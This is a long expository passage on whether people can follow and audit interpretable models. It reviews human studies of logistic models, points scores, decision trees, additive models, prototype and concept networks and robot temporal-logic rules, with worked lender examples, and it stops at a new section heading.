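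The straightened models had only a small advantage on direction, between 3 and 16 percentage points, and a larger one on size, between 23 and 50 points. For the logistic models, "I don't know" was the most common answer, followed by wrong answers, and few people were right. Two of the questions applied the same increase to the same feature of the same model. The probability rose by about 0.13 from a low starting point and by about 0.17 from a higher one, so the correct choices were "around 0.10" and "around 0.20".

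The survey did not reveal which model was logistic, and its instructions advised people to use intuition and not spend long on calculations, though they could use a calculator. Someone who knew the formula and had ten minutes would presumably do better. But the results show that even experienced readers who are given a logistic model's weights have a poor feel for how much its probabilities will change.

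The curve makes no difference to an officer who only needs to know whether the lender will approve a loan, because it never moves a case across the cut-off. Straightening the curve barely affected how well the models ranked cases on a collection of financial datasets, but it changed every risk below about 7% to 0% and every risk above about 93% to 100%. A manager checking how the lender treats its safest customers could not tell a 1% risk from a 6% risk.

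### One classifier, written as rules or as points

Studies that compare decision trees with weighted sums usually vary the classifier as well as the display. Researchers can isolate the effect of the display by writing the same classifier in two ways.

A points score is a weighted sum of yes-or-no conditions, usually with small whole-number weights. *Connecting Interpretability and Robustness in Decision Trees through Separation* (Moshkovitz, Yang and Chaudhuri, 2021) derives one from a bank's records to predict whether a client would open an account after a marketing call. The score adds 4 points if the bank has called before and 4 if an employment indicator is below a set level. It adds 2 points each if the client is at least 75, if the call came in the first quarter of the year, and if the previous call succeeded. The prediction is "yes" if the total exceeds 7.

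The same classifier can be written as a list of rules. The two four-point conditions together are enough, and so is either one with any two of the other three. If every combination of the five facts is possible, that makes seven rules with 20 conditions in total. A score that gives one point for each of ten facts and approves at five points becomes a much longer list, with 252 rules of five conditions each.

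An auditor can tell immediately from the points that being 75 or older never counts against a client. The rules make it obvious that no client gets a "yes" without at least one of the two four-point conditions, which a reader of the score would have to work out by adding 2, 2 and 2.

In *What do we even know about interpretability?*, Skirzynski, Ustun and Glassman tested how people used a classifier written as a score and as logically equivalent rules. People relied more on the score and made more serious errors with it. When the score's weights weren't whole numbers, which made it look more complicated, people behaved much as they did with the rules.

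The experiment doesn't establish whether small whole numbers made the score look trustworthy and led people to stop checking it. It also measured reliance rather than understanding, and a person can rely heavily on a model they understand well. A related experiment in *On Interpretability and Overreliance* (Skirzynski, Glassman and Ustun, 2024) supports the more general point that a model's form matters. It compared decisions people made using a black-box model with those they made using interpretable models, and found that overreliance varied among models that experts would consider equally interpretable.

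If people make different decisions when the same classifier is displayed in two ways, the shape of its decision boundary can't be the whole explanation. A study that finds trees easier to follow than weighted sums may have shown only that its flowchart was a better display than its table.

### What does it cost to turn a diagonal into a tree?

A lender that believes its officers will find trees easier to follow could convert its weighted sum into a tree. For example, if the weighted sum approves applicants whose income exceeds their debt, its boundary is a diagonal line. Each comparison in a tree uses only one feature, so the tree has to replace that line with a staircase.

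Suppose applicants are spread evenly over the chart, and measure both scores from 0 to 1. The tree first sorts income into m equal bands, each 1/m wide. Within a band, it approves everyone whose debt is below the income at the middle of the band. In the lower half of the band, this wrongly approves a small triangle of applicants whose debt is above their income. In the upper half, it wrongly refuses a triangle of applicants whose income is above their debt. The two short sides of each triangle are 1/(2m) long, so its area is 1/(8m²). There are two triangles in each of the m bands, so the tree and the weighted sum disagree on

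2m × 1/(8m²) = 1/(4m)

of all applicants. Every band ends in two leaves, one for approval and one for refusal.

| Income bands (m) | Leaves | Comparisons for one applicant | Disagreement with the weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 25% |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 12.5% |
| 4 | 8 | 3 | 6.25% |
| 8 | 16 | 4 | 3.125% |

With one band, the tree is a single cut-off on debt. That cut-off already agrees with the weighted sum on 75% of applicants, as does the lender's original income cut-off. This helps explain why people who learn a diagonal boundary from examples so often settle for one feature.

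Doubling the number of leaves halves the disagreement and adds only one comparison for each applicant, which is worthwhile for someone handling single cases. But the tree's boundary is still a staircase rather than a diagonal, and with scores in whole points from 0 to 100, it needs 201 leaves to match the weighted sum exactly. An officer could still decide any application with at most eight comparisons, though subtracting one number from the other would be quicker.

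As with other trees, the short path doesn't help a manager reviewing the whole policy, who has to notice that the debt cut-offs rise in step with income. The tree also gives misleading answers to counterfactual questions. With eight bands, incomes of 26 and 37 fall in the same band, where the debt cut-off is 31.25. The tree therefore approves an applicant with a debt of 30 at either income, which suggests that the extra 11 points make no difference. The weighted sum refuses this applicant at an income of 26 and approves them at 37.

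All the disagreements involve applicants whose income and debt are close, less than 6.25 points apart with eight bands. The 16-leaf tree makes no mistakes if the lender has no such applicants. If nearly all its applicants have almost equal income and debt, the same tree does little better than chance, because in each half of a band it gives nearly everyone the same answer when only about half of them should get it.

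Moshkovitz and colleagues prove more generally that, however large a tree the lender allows, there is some set of cases with two features that a straight line separates perfectly but on which no tree of that size does noticeably better than chance. They also prove that if cases keep a minimum distance from the boundary and every feature is limited to a fixed range, some single feature always gives useful information, and the tree size needed for a given accuracy depends on that distance and not on the number of features. The figure of 1/(4m) is therefore specific to evenly spread applicants, and a lender should measure the disagreement on its own applicants.

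A tree needs more leaves to approximate a weighted sum as features are added. Suppose the lender approves applicants whose income and savings together exceed their debt. Including savings adds one weight to the weighted sum, but a tree with eight bands for income and eight for savings needs a debt cut-off for each of the 64 combinations, which means 128 leaves.

Converting a tree into a weighted sum can be worse. A tree with four leaves reproduces the lender's exclusive-or exactly, but a weighted sum of the same two yes-or-no facts can get at most three of the four combinations right, whatever the weights. So a designer has to check which form can express the policy at a reasonable length before asking which one people read more easily.

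### People's own decisions often look like weighted sums

Older research on judgment suggests that weighing several things at once is natural, although the experiments with trees and worksheets might suggest otherwise. For decades, psychologists have recorded the decisions of doctors and other experts, fitted a weighted sum to them, and often found that the sum predicted the decisions well. Other researchers have studied how well such sums themselves perform. Rawshan and colleagues cite the psychologist Robyn Dawes, who wrote in the 1970s that simple weighted sums perform strongly, including some that give every feature the same weight.

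Newer evidence is similar. *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (2025) describes a model that represents a person's decisions in two stages. In two studies of people, a logistic classifier predicted each participant's decisions about as accurately as the two-stage model. On simulated decision-makers, whose true decision process the researchers knew, the two-stage model was more accurate in four of five cases.

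A weighted sum can fit a person's decisions well even if that person never added up weights. In the lender example, suppose an officer approves applicants only if income is at least 50 and debt is below 50, and never weighs one against the other. A psychologist who fits the weighted sum "approve if income exceeds debt by more than 33" will match the officer's decisions on about 92% of evenly spread applicants. Both rules favour high incomes and low debts, so they disagree only near the edges of the approved area. If the officer made a few inconsistent decisions, the psychologist might not notice the difference.

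Cases near those edges can reveal it. For example, the officer refuses an applicant with an income of 100 and a debt of 60, but the weighted sum approves them. The officer approves an applicant with an income of 52 and a debt of 48, but the weighted sum refuses them.

Even an officer who does weigh factors against each other may find printed weights hard to use. The psychologist calculates the weights afterwards from hundreds of decisions, and the officer may never have thought of them as numbers. Balancing income against debt intuitively is closer to the students' feature attribution than to Slack's worksheet, and it helps least when the total is close to the cut-off.

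## Do models built from readable parts let people predict the whole?

A weighted sum gives each feature one weight, so an extra dollar of income counts the same for a poor applicant as for a rich one. Designers have built more flexible models from parts that a person can still inspect one at a time, such as curves, example images or named concepts. In Lipton's terms, these models are decomposable. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019), a survey of the field, treats decomposability as a weaker property than simulatability, which also requires that a person be able to reason about the model as a whole.

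### Three curves and a total

Suppose the lender replaces its weights with three curves, each of which turns one feature into points:

- Income earns −30 points at 0, rises steadily to +10 at 50, then climbs more slowly to +20 at 100.
- Debt earns +10 points up to 40, then falls steadily to −20 at 100.
- Time in the current job earns −10 points at zero years, rises steadily to +10 at five years and stays there.

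The lender approves anyone whose points total at least 0. An officer can understand each curve in seconds. For example, more income always adds points, but each extra unit adds four times as many below 50 as above it.

An applicant with an income of 45, a debt of 70 and two years in the job gets +6, −5 and −2 points. The total is −1, so the lender refuses. An officer who reads the points off three printed graphs will get each one slightly wrong. If the typical error is 2 points per graph and the errors are independent, the typical error in the total is 2 × √3, or about 3.5 points. The officer will then wrongly predict an approval about 39% of the time.

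Reading more curves makes the officer's total less accurate. With 25 curves, the typical error in the total is 2 × √25, or 10 points, so an applicant who falls 10 points short will look like an approval about 16% of the time. With three curves, that would almost never happen. A screen that prints the points for each feature removes the reading errors, but the officer still has to add up 25 numbers.

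Next, the lender adds one interaction, which takes off 8 more points if income is below 50 and debt is above 60. The same applicant now has −9 points. Raising their income by 5, to 50, would be enough, because the penalty no longer applies there and the total jumps to +3. But the officer, using the unchanged income curve, calculates that they need 30 more, for an income of 75, where the curve has risen from +6 to +15 points.

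The income curve could also have looked different without changing any decision. The lender could lower it by 8 points everywhere below 50 and replace the penalty with an 8-point bonus for people whose income is below 50 and whose debt is 60 or less. Every applicant's total would stay the same, but the curve would jump at 50 instead of rising smoothly. *Interpretable Survival Analysis for Heart Failure Risk Prediction* (2023) describes the usual remedy, called purification, which gives each curve the full effect of its own feature and leaves only the remainder to the interactions. Purification determines which version to draw, but people still can't predict a decision from one curve.

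How a model combines its parts can determine whether it needs an interaction. The essay *Model Depth as Panacea and Obfuscator* gives the example of gemstones that cost $100 if small and red, $200 if small and blue, $300 if big and red, and $600 if big and blue. A model that adds has to start at $100, add $100 for blue and $200 for big, then add another $200 as an interaction for stones that are both. A model that multiplies needs no interaction, since blue doubles the price and big triples it.

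### Additive models in the hands of data scientists

The lender's three curves form a generalized additive model, or GAM. The general formula is

g(expected outcome) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₚ(xₚ) + interactions

Each f is a curve for one feature, and β₀ is a constant. The link function g sets the scale on which the parts add up. For a yes-or-no outcome, g is usually the logistic link, so, as with the weights in logistic regression, the same number of points changes the probability by different amounts depending on the starting probability.

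*Missing Values and Imputation in Healthcare Data* (2023) explains that raising a curve and lowering the constant by the same amount doesn't change any prediction. Designers therefore often shift each curve so that its average over the population is 0. A point above 0 then means "better than average on this feature" and doesn't show whether the lender approves.

A popular version, the explainable boosting machine, builds its curves from many small decision trees. The software cycles through the features repeatedly, using one feature at a time to fit a small tree to the remaining errors and adding that tree to the model. It then adds all the trees for each feature into one curve. The result can be accurate but jagged. *Shape Arithmetic Expressions* (2024) points out that many researchers tacitly assume people can understand any one-feature curve from a plot, however complicated it is. In their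 benchmark, Billa and colleagues classify explainable boosting machines as decomposable but not simulatable, which seems right.

In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company explore a model that predicted whether people earned more than $50,000. Six had an explainable boosting machine with its plots. The other five had a more complex model and SHAP, separate software that estimates how much each feature contributed to a prediction. The researchers built six common problems into the task. For instance, they changed the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, which made the predictions spike at that age.

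Only four of the 11 voiced any suspicion about the spike, and on average people noticed 2.5 of the six problems. One person using the additive model, whose plot showed the fault plainly, remarked that age 38 seemed to raise income the most: "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it".

In a follow-up survey of 197 data scientists, people with the additive model read its plots more accurately than people with SHAP read theirs, for example when asked which feature was the third most important. But across both tools, only 1.9% could accurately explain what the score on a single-feature plot measured, and 48% didn't understand it at all. The researchers scrambled the feature names for about half of the respondents, so that the least important features appeared to be the most important. Those respondents had less confidence in the model but rated it about as ready for use as the others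 did.

The 2020 work tested reading and noticing, but not prediction. Kaur, Conrad and colleagues (2024) included prediction in *Interpretability Gone Bad*, which gave 119 practitioners five multiple-choice questions about the same kind of income data. One question showed how much each feature had added or subtracted for one person, with the model's answer cropped out, and asked what the model had predicted and why. The right answer required weighing all the positive bars against all the negative bars. A tempting wrong answer cited only the large negative bar for the constant. Another question asked which change would flip a prediction.

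The 24 people with the additive model's plots got 44% of the answers right. A control group of 25, who had a different model and no ready-made explanations, got 59% and spent about five times as long on the questions. An interactive dashboard for the additive model didn't help, as its users scored 41%.

These scores are even worse than they look, because random guessing would get 40%, as two of the five options on each question counted as correct.

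The comparison with the control group is harder to interpret, because people in that group could write code to produce their own explanations. Many did, so the experiment mostly compares ready-made plots with plots that people had to make themselves. The score also combines all five questions, so it can't be used to tell how many people predicted the model's output correctly. Still, the participants were practitioners with more than three years' machine learning experience on average, and they scored close to chance with the plots.

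### Networks that compare pictures

A curve works for a feature like income, but a photograph's features are millions of pixels. One popular approach for images is the prototype network. The best-known example, ProtoPNet (2019), classifies a photo of a bird as follows.

1. A neural network converts each region of the photo into a list of numbers.
2. The model compares every region with its prototypes, which are small patches of training photos, and records the closest match for each one.
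3. It multiplies each similarity score by a weight, adds up the results for each species and picks the species with the highest total.

The model explains its classification by pointing out parts of the photo that look like parts of known birds, called prototypes. A typical version for 200 species has 2,000 prototypes. A related model, ProtoTree, arranges its prototypes in a decision tree and checks at each step whether that step's prototype is present in the photo.

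*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) reports the first human studies of ProtoPNet and ProtoTree, with 50 paid online participants in each. In one task, people saw a single prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was right. With ProtoPNet, they believed 73% of the correct predictions and 54% of the wrong ones. With ProtoTree, they believed 66% and 63%, so the explanation hardly helped them notice errors.

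In another task, people saw explanations for four possible species and had to pick the correct one. The researchers used photos that the models had classified correctly, so the correct species was also the model's prediction. People chose it 54.5% of the time with ProtoPNet and 33.8% with ProtoTree, compared with 25% for random guessing.

People struggled to judge whether a ProtoTree prototype was "present", and their similarity ratings had a correlation of just 0.06 with the model's own scores. The tree itself wasn't the problem. It had 511 decision points, but Kim and colleagues showed participants the earlier steps already completed and left them only the last two. Participants also got 86.5% on questions about a simple decision tree.

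Kim and colleagues also tested BagNet, which resembles an additive model for images. It scores small regions of a photo as evidence for each class, adds up the scores and picks the class with the highest sum. People saw four heatmaps of this evidence and had to say which class the model would choose, which should only require finding the strongest map. For bird photos, they succeeded 50% of the time when the model was right and 30% when it was wrong. The four maps evidently look much alike, even though each patch of colour is easy to read.

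Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023), in *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*, objected that this was unfair to prototype networks, because HIVE had hidden the similarity scores and sorted the prototypes by class, whereas the models use the scores and consider all the prototypes together. In three new tests, the researchers asked paid online participants whether a prototype picked out a sensible part of the subject, whether the matched region of a new photo showed the same thing, and which class the model would choose. For the last test, participants saw the ten prototypes with the highest scores, each with its relative score and a class number instead of a name.

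| Network | Prototype acceptable | Match acceptable | Model's class predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 65.5% | 40.4% | 96.0% |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 60.3% | 35.0% | 89.9% |
| SPARROW | 51.8% | 36.7% | 85.4% |
| TesNet | 95.2% | 43.0% | 92.9% |
| ProtoPool | 61.1% | 31.7% | 48.8% |
| ProtoTree | 89.6% | 35.0% | not tested |

In these results, readable parts didn't ensure that people could predict a model's answer, and people could sometimes predict it without them. People accepted only about half of SPARROW's prototypes but predicted its answer 85% of the time, because the page showed the scores and class numbers. If most of the high scores belong to class 14, the answer is probably 14, and people can work that out without looking at the pictures. This shortcut works badly for ProtoPool, where one prototype can count towards several classes.

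Together, the two studies suggest that people can tally similarity scores they are given but can't produce the scores themselves. An overseer who sees the scores could therefore predict ProtoPNet's answer quite well without being able to tell whether the scores make sense.

Even that may be optimistic, because Davoodi and colleagues used only photos for which the top ten prototypes were enough to reproduce the full model's decision. For ProtoPool on birds, this was true of only 12% of decisions, and keeping 100 of its 202 prototypes raised the figure to 39%.

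The matches look so poor because training rewards the network for getting the class right. A region only has to be closer to the right bird's prototype than to any other, even if the two don't look much alike. In an extreme case, Davoodi and colleagues found that a version of TesNet with seven prototypes for seven kinds of animal was about 88% accurate although its matches had little in common. *Birds look like cars* (2025) goes further and argues that prototype networks are at most explainable, not interpretable. Its reasoning matches Lipton's point that no family of models is interpretable in itself.

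Some evidence suggests that readable parts can help. *Principal Prototype Analysis on Manifold for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a study of a simulated driving agent with two groups of 25 people. The group that saw prototypes of the agent's behaviour anticipated its failures better than the group that saw no explanation, but didn't feel more confident. The prototypes may have helped because a whole driving scene is easier to compare by eye than a patch of feathers.

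### Concepts with names

A concept-bottleneck model is meant to avoid the problem of vague similarity by using named parts. One network estimates whether a photo shows each concept on a list that people chose in advance, such as "red wings" or "hooked beak". A second, usually simpler, model then predicts the species from those estimates alone. *Birds look like cars* suggests that this design looks more interpretable and robust than prototypes, partly because designers can control how many concepts it uses.

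The second stage is often a weighted sum, so predicting its answer from the concept estimates is no easier than for any other weighted sum of that length. The first stage is still an ordinary neural network, and an overseer who wants to predict the output from the photo has to guess its concept estimates. Kim and colleagues cite an analysis by Margeloiu and colleagues, who found that concepts learned by such models failed to correspond to the real-world concepts they were named after. An overseer who sees red wings in the photo could therefore be wrong to expect a high estimate for "red wings."

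Naming the concepts does make it easier to notice and fix errors in the model's estimates of them. If a bird plainly has brown wings and the model's estimate is red, a user can correct it and let the second stage recalculate. *A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks* (2025) describes systems that store such corrections for later use, and others that request corrections only for the concepts with the least certain estimates. The user doesn't have to predict the new answer in either case, because the model computes it, so being able to correct a concept is not evidence that a person can simulate the model.

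### Sparse networks and language models

Some researchers try to make an ordinary network readable by removing most of its connections. If each unit receives input from only three others, a person can check one unit quickly. But the number of routes can triple with each layer, so tracing a single output back through eight layers can mean following 3⁸, or 6,561, routes.

In 2025 Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI applied this idea to small language models. They trained the models with most weights fixed at zero, then cut each model down to the part it needed for a simple task, such as closing quoted text in code with the right kind of quotation mark. The remaining units often matched recognisable concepts. Gao and colleagues compared models by how few connections a task required, which measures the size of the explanation but not how well anyone can use it.

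A reader who follows the circuit for quotation marks should be able to predict which mark the model will use. But the model also chooses every other word and symbol in the program, and the circuit doesn't help predict those. So a particular behaviour of a language model may be interpretable long before its output as a whole is. An overseer would also notice a wrong quotation mark just by reading the code, without the circuit.

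### What readable parts are good for

Defenders of decomposable models can fairly reply that prediction is the wrong test for many jobs. Lipton describes a model that gave pneumonia patients a lower risk of death if they also had asthma. The pattern was real and arose because hospitals treated those patients more aggressively, so using the model to decide who needs care could have killed people. If the model has a separate term for asthma, a doctor can see the danger from that term alone, even if they can't calculate any patient's total score.

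Readable parts can also be easier to repair. *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks* (Donnelly, McTavish and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool for removing bad prototypes. The tool keeps the network and its prototypes fixed and computes in advance the range of last-layer weights that perform almost equally well on the training data. When a user rejects a prototype, the tool searches that range for a model that gives the prototype zero weight. This takes seconds, while retraining can take hours or days.

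To test it, the team added coloured squares to the training photos of 100 bird species, with a different colour for each species, so that the network would learn to rely on them. Of the network's 1,509 prototypes, 27 clearly focused only on a square. The team then paid members of the public to find and remove such prototypes. The 31 people whose work the team accepted took an average of 34 minutes, and their edits lowered the model's accuracy by only half a percentage point.

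That is a success for people with no training in machine learning, but the task was about as easy as an audit can be, because the participants knew that the fault was a coloured square, which no bird has. Even so, the team rejected another 20 submissions because people had found at most two of the 27 prototypes on the team's list or had removed too many from photos without squares. Only 4 of the 51 people earned the bonus for correcting every error within half an hour. The accepted participants removed about 81 prototypes each, three times the number on the list, so they probably removed some harmless ones too.

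An edit can also change parts the user didn't touch. In one of the team's examples, removing a prototype roughly doubled the weight of another, rather different one. Someone who had understood the old model would have to study the new one again.

The team also used the tool on a skin-cancer classifier with 21 prototypes. Ten of them seemed to focus on something other than the lesion or to duplicate another prototype. The tool removed nine, and accuracy rose from 70.4% to 71.0%. The tool's output indicated that removing the tenth would substantially reduce accuracy. When the team removed it anyway, accuracy fell to 57.9%. They could remove all ten and keep the original accuracy only after adding 25 new candidates, nine of which also focused mainly on the background.

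## Does being able to follow a model help people catch its mistakes?

Unlike the people who removed coloured squares from the bird classifier, most overseers don't know what kind of fault to look for. A loan officer, for example, handles one application after another and has to notice the occasional one that the model gets badly wrong. In the largest experiments on the question, people who could see a model's workings were either worse at correcting its big mistakes or no better than people who couldn't, even though seeing the workings ought to help.

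### Pricing apartments with the formula on screen

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues ran four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online. Participants used a weighted sum to help estimate the sale prices of apartments on the Upper West Side of New York. The screen listed eight facts about each apartment, including its floor area, distance from the subway, and number of bedrooms and bathrooms.

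The researchers varied whether the model used only two facts, bathrooms and floor area, or all eight, and whether people saw its weights or only the predicted price. The two-fact model added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. After rounding to the nearest $100,000, the two models gave the same price for every test apartment except one, so differences between the groups came almost entirely from what people saw on the screen.

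In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised on ten apartments and then worked through twelve more. For each one they guessed what the model would predict, saw its actual prediction, and gave their own estimate of the price. A comparison group priced the apartments without a model.

Ten of the twelve test apartments were ordinary. The other two were one-bedroom apartments with more bathrooms than bedrooms. One was real and had two bathrooms, and the other was invented and had three bathrooms in 726 square feet. The value of an extra bathroom depends on the number of bedrooms, and a plain weighted sum can't represent this interaction. The model therefore added $700,000 to the invented apartment's price for two extra bathrooms that a one-bedroom apartment hardly needs.

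Seeing a model's weights helped people predict its output only when there were few weights. People who saw the two-feature model's weights predicted best, and people who saw all eight weights predicted worst, even worse than people who saw no weights.

On the ordinary apartments, people who saw the model's two weights followed it no more closely than people given an eight-feature model with hidden weights. Most people would have done better by copying the model's price than by adjusting it.

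People who could see the weights stayed closer to the inflated price for the three-bathroom apartment than people who couldn't. They also made larger errors on the real two-bathroom apartment, where people with no model did better than people with one. A second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices cut to a tenth to resemble those in the rest of the country, gave much the same results.

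### Why did visible weights do harm?

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected information overload. A display full of numbers may distract people from the apartment itself, so they fail to notice its odd layout.

They also suggested that anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one already has in mind, may have played a role. People who saw the weights could simulate the model well, so they wrote down a price that was too high just before giving their own estimate. People without the weights seem to have assumed that the model would allow for the odd layout, so they guessed a lower prediction and had that number in mind when they gave their own estimate.

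In the third experiment, 1,000 people priced all twelve apartments before hearing about any model, then revised their prices after seeing a model's predictions. This time, showing people the model's weights did no measurable harm. They may have noticed the odd layouts while pricing the apartments without a model, or they may have anchored on their own first price.

The fourth experiment removed the anchor by not having people guess the model's prediction. All 800 participants used the two-feature model, with or without visible weights, and priced two one-bedroom, three-bathroom apartments, one of only 350 square feet. About half saw a message in red saying that the combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual and that they should take it into account.

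Without the message, people again stayed closer to the inflated prices when they could see the weights. People who got the message corrected the prices more, and the difference between visible and hidden weights was no longer significant for either apartment.

This shows that the harm doesn't depend on people writing down a simulated price first. It is weaker evidence that people were overloaded with information, because the display in this experiment had only two weights and a constant. Visible weights might instead make a bad price look justified. Three bathrooms at $350,000 each is a reason for a high price, and someone who has just checked the arithmetic may not ask whether the total makes sense.

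A pilot for the third experiment hints at this. Before seeing the model's prediction for a new apartment, people who had seen the two weights on earlier apartments gave first estimates that were closer to that prediction. They had apparently started to price apartments the way the model did. The red message would help under either explanation, because it points out the odd layout and includes an instruction to do something about it.

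Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest training a separate model to flag unusual cases and asking users for their own estimate first. They also suggest hiding the weights until a user asks for them, but they did not test this.

Showing people how a model works doesn't always do harm. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025) asked 280 people to predict hourly bicycle rentals with help from an additive model. Those who saw the model's curves had an average error of 109 bicycles, against 116 for those who didn't. When people had to choose whether to use the model, 64% of those who saw the curves chose it, against 60% of the others. Neither difference was significant, and the researchers calculate that reliably detecting such a small effect on accuracy would take about 1,300 participants. People saw the curves only once, before they started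 predicting, and the study included no large planted mistakes for them to catch. The result is therefore compatible with the housing experiments, but it gives no reason to expect much benefit from showing people a model's curves only once.

### Checking a robot's rules

The apartment buyers had to judge one prediction at a time, but someone who has to approve a whole policy must judge cases that haven't come up yet. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) tested this in *STL*, using robot rules written in signal temporal logic.

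This is a formal language for stating what must be true and when. A rule might require a robot to stay out of some area at every step from 5 to 20, or to reach a certain square within the first 30 steps. Researchers often call such rules interpretable, usually without testing the claim with people.

The 62 participants looked at a game of capture the flag on a grid. The blue robot wins if it reaches a flag and brings it home while avoiding red robots, which don't move. Each participant judged 30 pairs of a starting map and a set of rules, and had to say whether every path that obeyed the rules would win. There were three possible answers:

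- The rules are valid.
- The rules are invalid because no path can obey them.
- The rules are invalid because a path can obey them and still lose.

To see why this is hard, suppose the robot starts at home, and the rules require it to be at the flag at least once and at home at least once in the first 20 steps. A robot that fetches the flag and returns obeys both rules, but so does one that walks to the flag and stays there, because it started at home. Anyone who pictures the robot fetching the flag will probably accept these rules.

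Participants got 45% right on average, compared with the 33% expected from choosing at random among three answers. But half of the pairs were valid, so answering "valid" every time would have scored about 50%.

People usually judged valid rules correctly but misjudged rules that allowed a loss. Siu and colleagues suggest that many people looked for one winning path and stopped once they found it. This error is particularly bad in an overseer, whose job is to find the rules that shouldn't pass.

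Participants were only very slightly more confident when they were right than when they were wrong. Those who knew more about formal logic tended to score higher, but the 13 who knew it well were highly confident whether they were right or wrong. Translating the rules into English or drawing them as a decision tree made no significant difference to accuracy, although participants tended to prefer the English.

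In 2024 a group at the same laboratory, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, tried to improve the results with active learning, in which students work through a problem themselves instead of only reading about it. The group used a simpler game, in which a blue robot had to reach a goal within 30 steps without coming too close to a red one. Each of the 55 participants judged ten sets of rules as valid or invalid.

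Two of the groups had to draw paths before they answered, while a control group answered without drawing any. Answering "valid" required three paths that obeyed the rules and won, and answering "invalid" required one that obeyed the rules and lost. For one of the two drawing groups, software checked that the paths obeyed the rules.

Overall accuracy was 65%. It was 67% with the software, 66% for people who drew paths without it, and 62% in the control group. These differences were not significant, even though drawing the paths roughly doubled the time people took, from about 20 minutes to between 36 and 40.

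The rise from 45% in 2023 to 65% in 2024 doesn't necessarily mean that people had become better at the task. Random guessing would score about 33% in 2023, when there were three possible answers, and 50% in 2024, when there were two. The 2023 score was therefore about 18% of the way from guessing to perfect, and the 2024 score was 30% of the way. In 2023, people also got no credit if they saw that the rules were faulty but picked the wrong kind of fault. The 2024 experiment used a different game and longer rules, and its averages left out eight people who had given up.

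The tendency to accept bad rules may also depend on how the experiment is set up. In the 2024 study, accuracy did not differ significantly between valid and invalid rules. But Siu and colleagues found a similar tendency when they reanalysed an experiment by Greenman and colleagues, in which people with some training in logic judged whether a single sequence of events obeyed a rule. Those people did better overall, but had more trouble with sequences that broke the rule than with sequences that obeyed it.

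The paths people drew in 2024 help explain why the exercise made so little difference. When the rules were faulty, people who gave the wrong answer were more likely than people who gave the right one to have drawn paths that obeyed the rules. They could simulate the rules correctly, but drawing three winning paths can't show that no losing path exists. One participant found a better approach, which was to imagine that the robot was trying to lose.

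### Ruling out a bad case anywhere

One bad case proves that a policy has a fault, but proving that it has none requires checking every case or finding a shortcut that covers them all. The shape of the decision boundary determines which shortcuts exist.

Suppose the lender approves applicants whose income exceeds their debt by at least 20, and its manager wants to know whether anyone with a debt above 80 gets a loan. Scores are whole numbers from 0 to 100, so there are 20 possible debts above 80 and 101 possible incomes, or 2,020 kinds of applicant. The manager needs to check only the applicant with the highest income, 100, and the lowest debt, 81. The difference is 19, so the lender refuses. Every other kind of applicant in this group has a smaller difference, so the lender refuses them too.

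The lender's original weighted sum only requires income to exceed debt, so the same applicant gets a loan and the answer to the manager's question is yes.

The method works for any weighted sum. The manager sets every feature with a positive weight to the highest value the question allows and every feature with a negative weight to the lowest, then calculates one total, even if there are 20 features. If the lender refuses this applicant, it would refuse every applicant the question covers. If it approves, the manager should check that such a person could exist, because the most favourable values may not go together, such as an age of 25 and 30 years in the same job.

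Now suppose the lender uses a small decision tree instead:

- Income at least 50
  - Debt below 60: approve
  - Debt 60 or more, and at least ten years in the job: approve
  - Debt 60 or more, and less than ten years in the job: refuse
- Income below 50
  - Debt below 30: approve
  - Debt 30 or more: refuse

The manager can cross out the two endings that require a debt below 60 or below 30, but has to look at all three remaining endings to be sure of finding any approval. One of them is an approval, for people with a high income and at least ten years in the job.

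The manager could easily miss it by testing only a few applicants. If the manager tries one applicant with an income of 90, a debt of 85 and three years in the job, and another with an income of 40 and the same debt, the lender refuses both. The manager has simulated the tree correctly both times but may still reach the wrong conclusion about the policy, much like the people who drew three winning paths.

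Crossing out may not help much in a larger tree. If a full ten-level tree tests debt only in the last question on each path, at least 512 of its 1,024 endings remain.

### Which audit questions are easy for which model?

The manager's question suits a weighted sum, but other audit questions suit a tree. The manager's question is close to one that Barceló and colleagues analysed, whether certain facts about a case settle the answer regardless of the others. If "debt above 80" is one of the yes-or-no features, the manager is asking whether it settles a refusal. The table lists this question with the three described earlier and adds neural networks. "Easy" means that a computer has an efficient method, and "hard" means that no method is known to be efficient for every model of that kind.

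| Question about the model | Decision tree | Weighted sum | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do these facts settle the answer? | easy | easy | hard |
| What is the smallest change that flips this decision? | easy | easy | hard |
| What is the smallest set of facts that settles this decision? | hard | easy | hard |
| How many possible cases does the model approve? | easy | hard | hard |

Counting the possible applicants a decision tree approves is easy because each applicant reaches only one ending. With ten yes-or-no features, there are 1,024 possible applicants. If a path ends after three questions, the other seven features can take any value, so 2⁷, or 128, applicants follow that path. Adding up the applicants on every path that ends in approval gives the total.

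A weighted sum has no endings to add up, and a huge number of feature combinations may pass the cut-off. If the weights are small whole numbers, as in a points score, a computer can still count them by taking the features one at a time and keeping a table of how many combinations produce each total. For other weights, it can efficiently calculate a close approximation. Barceló and colleagues prove that neither method carries over to neural networks in general, under standard assumptions about what computers can do efficiently.

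The smallest set of facts that settles a decision is easier to find for a weighted sum than for a tree. With a weighted sum, a computer can rank the facts by how strongly each one supports the decision and add them in that order until the remaining facts can't reverse the decision. A tree has no such ranking, because the importance of one fact depends on which others are already in the set.

If a lender must show that no one above a certain level of debt gets a loan, it can do so in one calculation with a weighted sum. If it must report how many possible combinations of inputs lead to approval, a decision tree is more convenient. But that count treats every combination as equally likely, so a manager would usually learn more by running the model on the lender's actual applicants.

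### What can software take over?

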